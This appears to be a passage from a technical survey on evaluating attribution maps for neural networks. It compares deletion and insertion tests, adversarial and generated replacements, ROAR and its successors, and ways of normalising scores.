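Two other tests use an adversarial attack as the replacement itself. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper change every colour value in the picture by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255:

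$$x^{*}=x+\tfrac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

$L$ is the loss, which grows as the network becomes less confident in the true class, so the sign determines whether to raise or lower each value. People can't see the change, but it usually makes the network misclassify the picture. The test skips pictures for which the attack fails. It then restores the original pixels in the map's order and computes the area under the probability curve. A larger area is better.

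They tested 14 attribution methods on 15 combinations of a dataset and a convolutional network, and added two maps that should rank lowest: random values and the output of an edge detector. Their test ranked the random map last and the edge map second to last in all 15 cases. Insertion from a blurred picture ranked the random map last in 12 cases and the edge map second to last in 12, while deletion did so in two and three cases respectively. Their test's rankings also agreed better across the 15 combinations, with an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.466, against 0.432 for blurred insertion and 0.236 for deletion. This is a substantial improvement on deletion, but the lead over blurred insertion is small compared with the spread of 0.25 to 0.31 between pairs of combinations.

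The winners were SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, which took first and second place on all three datasets. With blurred insertion, averaged over the same data, SmoothGrad came twelfth of the 14 methods and the plain gradient came last. The design of the attack probably explains much of this. For a small enough change,

$$L(x^{*})-L(x)\approx\frac{1}{255}\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

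Restoring pixel $i$ then recovers confidence in proportion to the size of its gradient, so the gradient map gives the best order. RISE has a similar advantage when the deletion test uses RISE's own replacement. The approximation can't be exact here, since SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient, but it does explain why the curve rose or held level at 97% of steps, against about 65% for the other tests. The attack picked each change because it lowers the confidence, so undoing the change should raise it.

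In the four-region linear model, the best order under zero replacement is map P's, which starts with region 1. An attack that moves every value by the same small amount lowers the output in proportion to the weights (2, 5, 1, 0), so its best order starts with region 2. After rescaling, that order scores 0.75 on the adversarial test and map P scores 0.656. If region 2 had the value 0, replacing it with zero would change nothing, but attacking it would still lower the output the most. The adversarial test therefore measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each region, which can differ from how much the region contributed to the output.

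Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper argue that their altered pictures stay close to the training distribution because the colour histogram barely changes. That shows only that the pixel values change little. They also note that many other patterns of ±1 don't affect the output at all. The attack succeeds because its pattern is carefully chosen, and training photographs are unlikely to contain it. The altered picture could produce hidden activations far from those of any natural picture.

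### A stronger attack and a different winner

*AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) uses a stronger attack that takes ten steps instead of one. It sets the size of the change so that replacing the whole input with the attacked values lowers accuracy to about chance. The test copies the attacked values into the highest-ranked regions in one run and the lowest-ranked regions in another, and measures the area between the two accuracy curves. The paper compares this replacement with zeros and with interpolation on images, audio and EEG signals.

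One of their checks tests whether a replacement ranks the attribution methods in the same order in both runs. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. But on ImageNet, interpolation was the most consistent with all three networks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. Hsieh and colleagues point out that consistency doesn't prove that a test is unbiased, since a replacement that leaves evidence behind can also be consistent.

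Another check uses a random map, for which the two curves should coincide. On images, the average gap was 0.000 for AIM, −0.001 for zeros and 0.022 for interpolation. This check is weak because, as with SRG, a random order has an expected gap of zero for any replacement, however unnatural. A large gap would suggest too few random orders or code that treats the two directions differently.

Chance accuracy on the fully replaced input doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because the network may be highly confident in a wrong class.

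The two adversarial tests also rank maps differently, so a good result on one doesn't carry over to the other. On pictures, SmoothGrad-CAM++, which combines internal feature maps with noise-averaged gradients, scored best on AIM, and the plain gradient came seventh of eight. In the earlier test, the plain gradient came second of 14 and SmoothGrad-CAM++ came eleventh. The studies share three network designs and two of their three picture datasets. The size of the attack could explain the reversal, because the argument for the gradient map holds only for small changes, but the tests also differ in how they compute the score.

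### Which replacement to use, and what to check

Generated content works well for testing the removal of a whole object from an ordinary photograph, as long as the surroundings don't contain the same evidence. It works poorly for removing scattered pixels, or backgrounds that the generator can reconstruct from the rest of the image.

To test whether a network relies on the background, the generator shouldn't receive any of the original background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) shows how to do this for a network that detects seals. In one set of pictures, a generative model painted ice or water over the seals, and in another it replaced them with boats. For a third set, the model painted new backgrounds on blank canvases, and the original seals were placed on top. Applied to the husky, the last procedure would put the dog on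 a beach and reveal the network's reliance on snow.

A fixed replacement is better when comparing networks on identical altered pictures, or when the claim is about a specific change, such as painting a region grey. Adversarial replacements test sensitivity to small changes. They can be one replacement among several, but they shouldn't be the only evidence that a network relied on a region.

Generated pictures need checks of their own:

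1. Look inside the filled region for whatever the test was meant to remove. The tested network can't be the judge, because its output is the thing being measured. The seal study re-ran the detector to measure the effect of each edit and separately had experts compare the pictures side by side.
2. Measure how close the filled region is to the original, leaving out the kept pixels, which always match. Unless the region really was unremarkable, a very close match is a warning that the generator restored it.
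3. Run random orders through the same generator. If a random scatter of kept pixels scores as well as the map, the generator is supplying the evidence.
4. Compare the finished pictures for the maps under test. If different masks lead to nearly the same picture, the scores can't separate the maps.
5. Draw several fills for each mask and report the spread.
6. Regenerate an irrelevant patch of the same size as a control. If the output falls there too, the network may be reacting to traces of the generator.
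7. Repeat the test with a second generator, preferably one trained on other data. A generator trained on the classifier's own photographs may have learned the same association between huskies and snow.

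## Retraining or fine-tuning the model on masked inputs

Filling the masked regions with generated content makes an altered picture resemble those the network was trained on. The alternative is to keep the grey patches and train a network on pictures that contain them. If accuracy still falls in this retraining test, unfamiliarity with grey patches can't be the reason. But the test then uses a different network from the one the attribution map describes.

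### ROAR and its random control

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which became the standard retraining test:

1. Train a network and make an attribution map for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scored 10% of the pixels with the mean colour.
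3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Average the accuracy over five new networks, then repeat the procedure for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the method found the pixels that mattered. The test scores an attribution method over a whole dataset, not the map of a single picture.

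Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of making maps for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They added two controls that don't use the network, a random choice of pixels and the Sobel edge detector.

The random control provides the best argument for retraining. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held enough information to classify most of the images, so lost information can't explain why the original network's accuracy fell so far.

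Most attribution methods then failed to beat the random control. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, including a reverse test that kept only the highest-scored 10% of the pixels:

| Map | Highest 90% removed (lower is better) | Only highest 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
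| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |

Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image before averaging them. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those maps, did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared in the removal test, where the retrained model's accuracy fell to 10.41%. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the random control.

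Hooker and colleagues wrote that the three basic methods did worse than random at every removal level. Their figures show one exception. Guided Backprop narrowly beat the random control on all three datasets when they removed only 10% of the pixels.

The ROAR paper set the reverse test aside because it separated the methods less clearly, but the reverse test also favored different methods. With a tenth of the pixels kept, each of the three basic methods, which ROAR had rejected, beat its own SmoothGrad-Squared version on all three datasets.

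### A new network can use what the old one ignored

In the earlier example, the model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. A correct map ranks $x_1$ first. When ROAR deletes $x_1$ from the training data, the new model learns to use $x_2$ instead, and its accuracy stays at 100% until $x_2$ is deleted too. The correct map therefore gets the worst possible score, as does a map that ranks $x_2$ first.

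Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem and tested several removal levels partly to expose it. A sudden drop in accuracy at some level would suggest that the last redundant copy had been removed. Such a drop can show that the data contain copies, but not which copy the original model used.

A good ROAR score can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, each black or white at random, in which the first pixel determines the label. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score, even if the original network learned nothing, because a network retrained on only the second pixel can do no better than guess. *GANMEX* (2020) also concludes that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than how one particular network works.

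The synthetic experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR also illustrates this. Each example had 16 features that shared a strong source of noise, and only four of them also contained a signal about the label. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly unless they retrained the model, in which case it held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only the retrained result was correct.

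But a linear model can benefit from features that contain no signal. If $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the same noise alone, then $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal, and deleting $x_2$ leaves the noise in the output. The original model very probably used the 12 features this way, and if so, the fast drop correctly showed that it depended on them. A retrained model could cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features. The curve without retraining therefore shows which features the original model depended on, while the retrained curve shows which features contain information about the label.

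### Reading the class from the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the mask itself can also reveal the class. Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR paints it grey. The retrained network can then classify every picture correctly from the position of the grey patch. The better the map, the more reliably the patch indicates the class.

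To measure the effect on real data, they trained a network on the masks without any pixel values. The masks came from attribution maps for images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For some maps, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their analysis uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a class $C$, a mask $M$ and an altered picture $x'$,

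$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the altered picture gives about the class once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask gives by itself. The last term is the information the mask would add once the altered picture is known. If the replacement is a flat grey, anyone can work out the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class. In the left-or-right example, where the classes are equally common and the hole is the only clue, the equation becomes $1=0+1-0$ bits.

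Rong and colleagues therefore looked for a replacement that hides the mask. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves all their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the averages.

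With this replacement, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight attribution methods. The table gives rank correlations on CIFAR-10, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Comparison | Flat replacement | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained and original network, most relevant pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original network, least relevant pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |
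| The two removal orders, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The two removal orders, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |

ROAD (remove and debias) drops the retraining. It is an ordinary deletion test, run on the original network, with a replacement that is harder to detect.

The evidence that ROAD gives more consistent results is weaker on other data. On Food-101, the original network's rankings under the two removal orders agreed with each other slightly less when using ROAD's replacement values than when using a flat value. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used ROAD to rank eight methods in four test cases, with two networks trained on different datasets, and the rankings still disagreed. Some of that disagreement may be correct, because a method can work well on one network and badly on another.

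Like generated content, interpolation also restores evidence when the gaps are small, so ROAD should favour maps that mark solid regions.

### Solid holes and scattered ones

Song and colleagues tested how much the shape of the removed area matters when the maps contain no information about the network. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either random scattered pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained the network. With half of each image removed, accuracy was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 61.95% and 5.33%. Removing scattered pixels leaves a coarse version of the whole bird, while a rectangle can cover the bird completely.

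Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original map, so they argue that a better score is not by itself evidence of a more informative map.

Blurring can remove noise from a map and so improve the ranking of its regions without adding information, which weakens the argument about information. The two random controls are more convincing evidence, because neither contains any information about the network to begin with.

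*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect in ROAR on CIFAR-10, where smoothing the paper's own maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' large lead over scattered random pixels may be due to the shape of the removed region, and a random rectangle would have been a harder control to beat.

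### F-Fidelity and random masks

The shape of the hole can reveal the class only if the network has seen holes whose shapes depend on the class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by training on random holes:

1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy on pictures with random pixels or patches removed, up to a share $\beta$ of the picture (10% by default).
2. Take the $s$ elements that the map scores highest and remove a random half of them, but never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole picture.
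3. Check whether the copy still gives the right answer, and repeat with 50 random selections.
4. Subtract the average accuracy from the copy's accuracy on intact pictures. A larger difference is better.
5. Do the same with the elements outside the top $s$, where a smaller difference is better.

For a picture of $d$ pixels, step 2 removes the share $\min(0.5,\ \beta d/s)$ of the $s$ marked pixels. A 32-by-32 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the limit is 102. If the map marks 100 pixels, the test removes 50 of them. If it marks 512, half would be 256, which exceeds the limit, so the test removes 102.

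Removing a random 10% of each picture lowered a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.23% to 41.81%. The fine-tuned copy recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, scoring 72.97% on masked pictures and 73.10% on intact ones.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues made six versions of a map, replacing a growing share of it with noise, from none to all. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order when they removed the highest-scored elements. Its signs are the reverse of those in the paper, so 1 is a perfect match and −1 is exactly the wrong order. The third test, R-Fidelity, also removes only a random part of what the map marks, but it runs on the original network.

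| Dataset and starting map | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, the more noise a Grad-CAM map contained, the better it scored in both ordinary deletion and ROAR. In ordinary deletion, noise scatters the holes, which can disturb a network more than one solid hole does. In ROAR, noise may hide the class information in the shape of Grad-CAM's mask. That would be the opposite of the bias that Song and colleagues found, so a solid mask can help or hurt a map's ROAR score, depending on the data.

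R-Fidelity recovered the order perfectly in three of the four rows without any training, so most of F-Fidelity's advantage comes from removing less. Fine-tuning clearly helped in one row. When the tests removed the low-scored elements instead, all four, including ordinary deletion, recovered the order perfectly in every row.

On text, ordinary deletion was nearly perfect in both directions. Fine-tuning was less necessary for the text models, since removing 10% of the input lowered one film-review classifier's accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82%. Zheng and colleagues recommend masking random parts of the input first and using ordinary deletion without fine-tuning if accuracy drops little.

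F-Fidelity still tests a fine-tuned copy of the original network. In the example with two equal inputs, random masking sometimes hides $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ visible, so the copy learns to use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is missing. Both networks are 100% accurate on intact data, but deleting $x_1$ no longer changes the copy's output. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that the copy uses the same evidence as the original. A better check is to give both networks inputs with the same small deletions and compare the changes in their logits, although some of the difference will come from the original's sensitivity to grey patches.

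### The pixels with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) give another reason why good methods fail ROAR. Some class information survives the removal, and they trace much of this "residual information" to pixels with negative scores. Suppose a patch of white fur is stronger evidence for "Samoyed" than for "Pomeranian". In a picture of a Pomeranian, the patch gets a negative score, so ROAR removes it last. Once the rest of the dog is gone, a new network can learn to recognise Pomeranians by that patch.

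A patch can raise the logit for the right class and still get a negative score if the map explains the probability. Suppose the Pomeranian and Samoyed logits are 2 and 0 without the patch, and 3 and 2 with it. The patch then lowers the probability of "Pomeranian" from 0.88 to 0.73.

The 2018 ImageNet figures support this account. When the top 90% of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients were removed, a new network trained on the remaining, lowest-scored 10% reached 68.20% accuracy. Training on only the top 10% gave 70.38%, and training on a random 10% gave about 63.6%, so both ends of the ranking were more informative than random pixels. Hooker and colleagues had also found that squaring the basic maps, which removes the signs, made them slightly better than the random control.

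A retrained network can use a pixel with a negative score as evidence for any class, so one correction is to remove pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores. The advice to keep the sign still holds for an ordinary deletion test, which follows one class in the original network.

Cai and colleagues prefer a second correction, which keeps the highest-scored pixels and removes the rest. To save time, they also fine-tune the model instead of retraining it. The version that needs the least compute, KAFT-C, freezes the hidden layers and refits only the last layer on 10% of the training images.

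In their small experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random in ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed. Integrated Gradients did best of the three in every version of the keep test. On ImageNet, they measured the area between two accuracy curves, one from keeping the highest-scored pixels and one from removing those with the largest absolute scores. A larger area is better.

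| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Part of the argument for these tests is circular. Cai and colleagues expect Integrated Gradients to be the best of the three basic methods on theoretical grounds, and they treat its first place as a sign that the keep tests are valid. But when it did badly on Swin-T, they looked for the fault in the method, not in the tests. The tests also fill removed pixels with the same reference that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives it an advantage.

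Their explanation of the failure is still plausible. For $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$, the gradient is zero everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero even though $f$ depends on both. Adding noise moves the path off the diagonal, which could explain why the smoothed version did so well.

Masks that reveal the class also distort keep tests. In ROAR, such a mask raises the accuracy, which counts against the map, but in a keep test higher accuracy counts in the map's favour. Rong and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a worthless map gets a perfect score by masking from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. Freezing the hidden layers limits what KAFT-C can learn from the mask but doesn't rule out a leak. Training the same last layer on masks without pixel values would show how much of the score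 comes from the leak.

### Leaving the patches out

Vision transformers can run with patches left out of the input, which avoids having to replace the patches or retrain the model. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared this with blacking patches out. They removed 16-by-16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, painting them black for a ResNet50 and leaving them out for ViT-S, a small transformer.

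As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This was the first description of missingness bias, which Sridhar and colleagues later measured in brain scans. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The transformer's predictions changed much later, and usually to a related class.

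The bias made a simple deletion test uninformative for a ResNet. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet and a transformer by removing the patches that a map ranked highest and counting how often the prediction changed. For each network, they used its own LIME map, a LIME map from a network of the same design with different starting weights, one from the other design, and a random map. On the ResNet, all four maps changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own map changed the most predictions, followed by the map from the same design, while the other two had little effect. The transformer's own map had some advantage because LIME also works by removing patches, but the ResNet's own map had the same kind of advantage and still did no better than a random one.

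Jain and colleagues then retrained the ResNet and the transformer with a random half of the patches missing from each image. The ResNet's own map now came first, and the transformer's results barely changed. They made new maps for the retrained networks, so each map was tested on the network it described. Anyone who can choose how a network is trained before it is deployed can do the same, and then the test doesn't require a separate retrained network.

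Leaving out patches keeps the model's original weights, but the transformer wasn't trained on incomplete images. Its attention weights still sum to 1, so the remaining patches share the weight the missing ones would have had. The small effect of retraining suggests that leaving out patches did little harm in ViT-S, but other transformers need the same check. The test also can't assess detail finer than a patch.

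### What each test costs, and which network it describes

ROAR takes a lot of compute because it trains separate networks for every attribution method and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared 8 methods at 5 levels with 3 repeats, which required training 120 networks, so it used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train one ResNet50 on four GPUs. At that rate, training the 25 networks that ROAR needs for one method on ImageNet would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. ROAR also needs an attribution map for each of the 1.3 million training images. With 8,000 masks per map, RISE would run the network about ten billion times.

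On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues took 3,903 seconds to evaluate one method with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. An ordinary deletion test with a flat replacement took 18 seconds. According to Cai and colleagues, KAFT-C needs a hundredth of the compute of full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data for a tenth of the training time. F-Fidelity needs only one fine-tuning however many methods it compares, but it runs the model on 50 selections at each mask size. With the 19 mask sizes that Zheng and colleagues used, that makes 950 runs per picture for each direction of the test.

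The table assumes a comparison of ten attribution methods at five removal levels, without repeats.

| Test | Network that takes the test | Extra training | What a good score shows about the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New networks | 50 full trainings | Nothing directly, because the score concerns information in the data |
| Keep and retrain | New networks | 50 full trainings | Nothing directly, for the same reason |
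| KAFT-C | The original hidden layers with a new last layer | 50 short fine-tunings | Its hidden layers extract useful information from the marked pixels, if the mask doesn't reveal the class |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | 1 fine-tuning | The marked pixels matter to it too, if the copy responds to small deletions as it does |
| ROAD | The original | None | Its output changes when interpolated values replace the marked pixels |
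| Leaving out patches | The original transformer | None | Its output changes when the marked patches are absent |

KAFT-C has the same limitation as the sentiment probes that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained on GPT-2. A new last layer can learn to use information in the hidden activations that the original last layer never used.

ROAR is the right test when the question is how well a newly trained model can perform without certain inputs. Suppose an engineer is deciding which of a machine's twenty sensors to leave off its next version, and will train a new fault detector on the remaining ones. The engineer needs to know how accurate the new detector will be, not which sensors the old one relied on.

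## Reading deletion and insertion scores

Most papers keep the original network and report two averages for each attribution method, one for deletion and one for insertion. A deletion score of 0.2 means that the network's output averaged 0.2 on the way from the intact picture $x$ to the fully replaced picture $r$. Whether that is an excellent or a poor result depends on the outputs for $x$ and $r$ and on how much lower the average could have been with another removal order.

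### What determines the area

A deletion curve starts at the model's output on the intact image. A straight decline from a probability of 0.3 to zero has an area of 0.15, and a straight decline from 0.95 has an area of 0.475. The first score is better only because its curve starts lower, since both curves lose the same fraction of their starting value at each step.

The deletion curve ends at the network's output on the fully replaced picture, which can be surprisingly high. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and on ten sets of small medical images. For a ResNet-50 that classifies breast ultrasound scans, the plain gradient had a poor deletion score of 0.915, higher than its insertion score of 0.855. A deletion score that high means the output stayed high for nearly the whole run.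 The most likely reason is that the network, which has to put even an empty picture in one of its two classes, chose the same class as it did for the scan.

Between the two ends, the map affects the area only through how it ranks the regions. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, using one attribution map for a picture of a bird. They multiplied the map's scores by a constant and applied softmax. Larger constants concentrate the map on its highest point without changing the order. Their four versions range from a broad glow to a small spot but have identical deletion and insertion scores.

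We can reproduce the effect with four regions scored 4, 3, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these scores into shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If we multiply the scores by 3 first, the shares become 95%, 4.7%, 0.2% and 0.01%. A reader of the second map would conclude that the network relied on a single region. Neither test can show whether that is true, because both use only the ranking of the regions, which is the same in the two maps.

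### Random, reversed and best orders

A score is easier to judge next to the scores of other orders on the same picture. The simplest reference is a random order. For an additive model its average area is halfway between the two end outputs, but interactions between regions change this. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out the general case. In a random order of $n$ regions, the last member of a group of $m$ regions comes at position

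$$\frac{m(n+1)}{m+1}$$

on average. The two goldfish from earlier, either of which is enough for an output of 1, keep the output at 1 until the second fish goes. With many regions, that happens on average two-thirds of the way through. The horse and cart lose the output as soon as the first of them goes, on average one-third of the way through.

| How two decisive regions combine | Best deletion score | Average for random orders | Worst deletion score |
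|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | near 0 | 0.50 | near 1 |
| Redundant (two goldfish) | near 0 | 0.67 | near 1 |
| Joint (horse and cart) | near 0 | 0.33 | near 1 |

A deletion score of 0.5 is therefore better than chance for the goldfish and worse than chance for the cart. Since nobody knows in advance how a network combines its regions, the experimenter has to measure the chance score by running random deletion orders instead of assuming it is 0.5. Randomly scattered pixels are a poor control for a map that marks solid areas. A copy of the map shifted to a random position would be fairer, because it keeps the map's texture.

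The reversed order requires no extra runs if both tests use the same replacement, because its deletion score is the map's insertion score.

Finding the best order requires a search. Trying every order is possible only for a handful of regions. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search instead:

1. Remove each word of the text by itself and record the result.
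2. Keep the $B$ best choices, where $B$ is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these by every word that is still in place, and again keep the $B$ best partial orders.
4. Repeat until the orders include every word.

They ran it with 100 beams on a sentiment classifier for film reviews. Their two measures are comprehensiveness, the average drop in output as the highest-ranked words are deleted, and sufficiency, the average shortfall from the full output as those words are restored. The percentages below, calculated from their results, show how much of the gap between the random score and the searched order's score each method covers.

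| Order | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Share of the way | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0% | 0.212 | 0% |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 21% | 0.108 | 54% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 56% | 0.040 | 90% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 59% | 0.044 | 88% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 75% | 0.034 | 93% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 89% | 0.033 | 93% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 100% | 0.020 | 100% |

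Against these references, LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.682 is close to the search's best of 0.740, and the plain gradient's 0.327 is only a little better than chance. On sufficiency, four of the five methods fall between 88% and 93%, so that measure hardly separates them. The best possible comprehensiveness may be higher than 0.740, because beam search can miss the best order and this search optimised the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

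The most accurate map doesn't always give the best-scoring order. Hama and colleagues give a model with three inputs that add 3, 2 and 1 to the output, plus an interaction between the first two. If the interaction is −1.5, the exact Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the inputs in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Swapping the last two gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which has a larger area under the curve. The Shapley values are still correct by their own definition, but they average over all orders, and the insertion test uses only one.

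### Normalising by the two ends

The outputs at the two ends provide a simple normalisation:

$$\tilde A=\frac{A-f(r)}{f(x)-f(r)}$$

After normalization, the intact image scores 1 and the fully replaced image scores 0, so curves that start and end at different values share a scale.

The formula becomes unstable when the two outputs are close. For example, if $f(x)=0.62$, $f(r)=0.60$ and the deletion score is 0.55, the normalised score is −2.5, and a change of 0.01 in the area moves it by 0.5. A few pictures with a small gap can therefore dominate an average. If $f(r)$ is higher than $f(x)$, the denominator is negative and better maps get worse scores. Averaging the areas and the end outputs over all pictures before dividing is safer, although this still fails if the two average outputs are close. Leaving out pictures with a small gap is also reasonable if the paper states the cut-off and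 how many pictures it removed.

Scores from different networks aren't necessarily comparable, even when the networks give the same outputs on the full and empty inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two toy models that both output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one. Each takes two pairs of inputs, worth 0.7 and 0.3. The OR model adds a pair's value if either input is present, and the AND model adds it only if both are. Across all deletion orders, the average drop in output, where higher is better, ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model. The worst possible map of the AND model therefore scores higher than the best possible map of the OR model.

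They found the same problem in real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but mediocre for the second. They counted eleven studies published at leading conferences that had compared such scores between networks.

Their remedy is to rescale each score between the worst and best attainable for that network and input:

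$$\frac{A-A_{\text{worst}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{worst}}}$$

The printed equation for rescaling subtracts the wrong limit in the numerator, but the algorithm is correct. Rescaling changed the ranking of networks much more than the ranking of attribution methods. On long Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the original and rescaled sufficiency scores was 0.47 for networks and 0.97 for methods. Someone comparing methods on a single network can usually skip the search for the limits.

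The search needs about $BN^2$ runs for $B$ beams and $N$ regions. With 5 beams and a hundred words, that is 50,000 runs, which took Edin and colleagues about a minute on a fast graphics processor. One set of news articles needed 1,000 beams, perhaps because several words had to be removed together before the output changed. The search is impractical for single pixels, but a picture divided into 49 squares needs only about 12,000 runs with 5 beams.

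### When the second score adds nothing

Suppose the model is additive and both tests use the same replacement. Let $\delta_i$ be the drop in output from replacing region $i$, and let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked regions. After $k$ steps, the outputs in the deletion and insertion tests are

$$D_k=f(x)-\sum_{i\in S_k}\delta_i,\qquad I_k=f(r)+\sum_{i\in S_k}\delta_i$$

The sums cancel, so $D_k+I_k=f(x)+f(r)$ at every step. The areas therefore obey the same rule:

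$$A_{\text{del}}+A_{\text{ins}}=f(x)+f(r)$$

You can calculate the insertion score from the deletion score and the two end outputs, without running the insertion test. Hama and colleagues prove an equivalent result for areas measured from the straight line between the two ends.

For a model that isn't additive, the quantity

$$D_k+I_k-f(x)-f(r)$$

measures the interaction between the top $k$ regions and the rest. It is positive if either group can produce the output without the other, and negative if the output needs both. With only two regions, the goldfish have a deletion score of 0.75 and an insertion score of 0.75, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The horse and cart score 0.25 on each test, for a total of 0.5.

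The size of the departure also depends on the map. Suppose a picture has 100 regions, two of which are goldfish. If the map ranks the fish first and second, they are in different groups only at the first step, and the two scores add up to 1.01. If it ranks them first and last, the total is 1.99. A total close to $f(x)+f(r)$ therefore doesn't prove that the network is additive.

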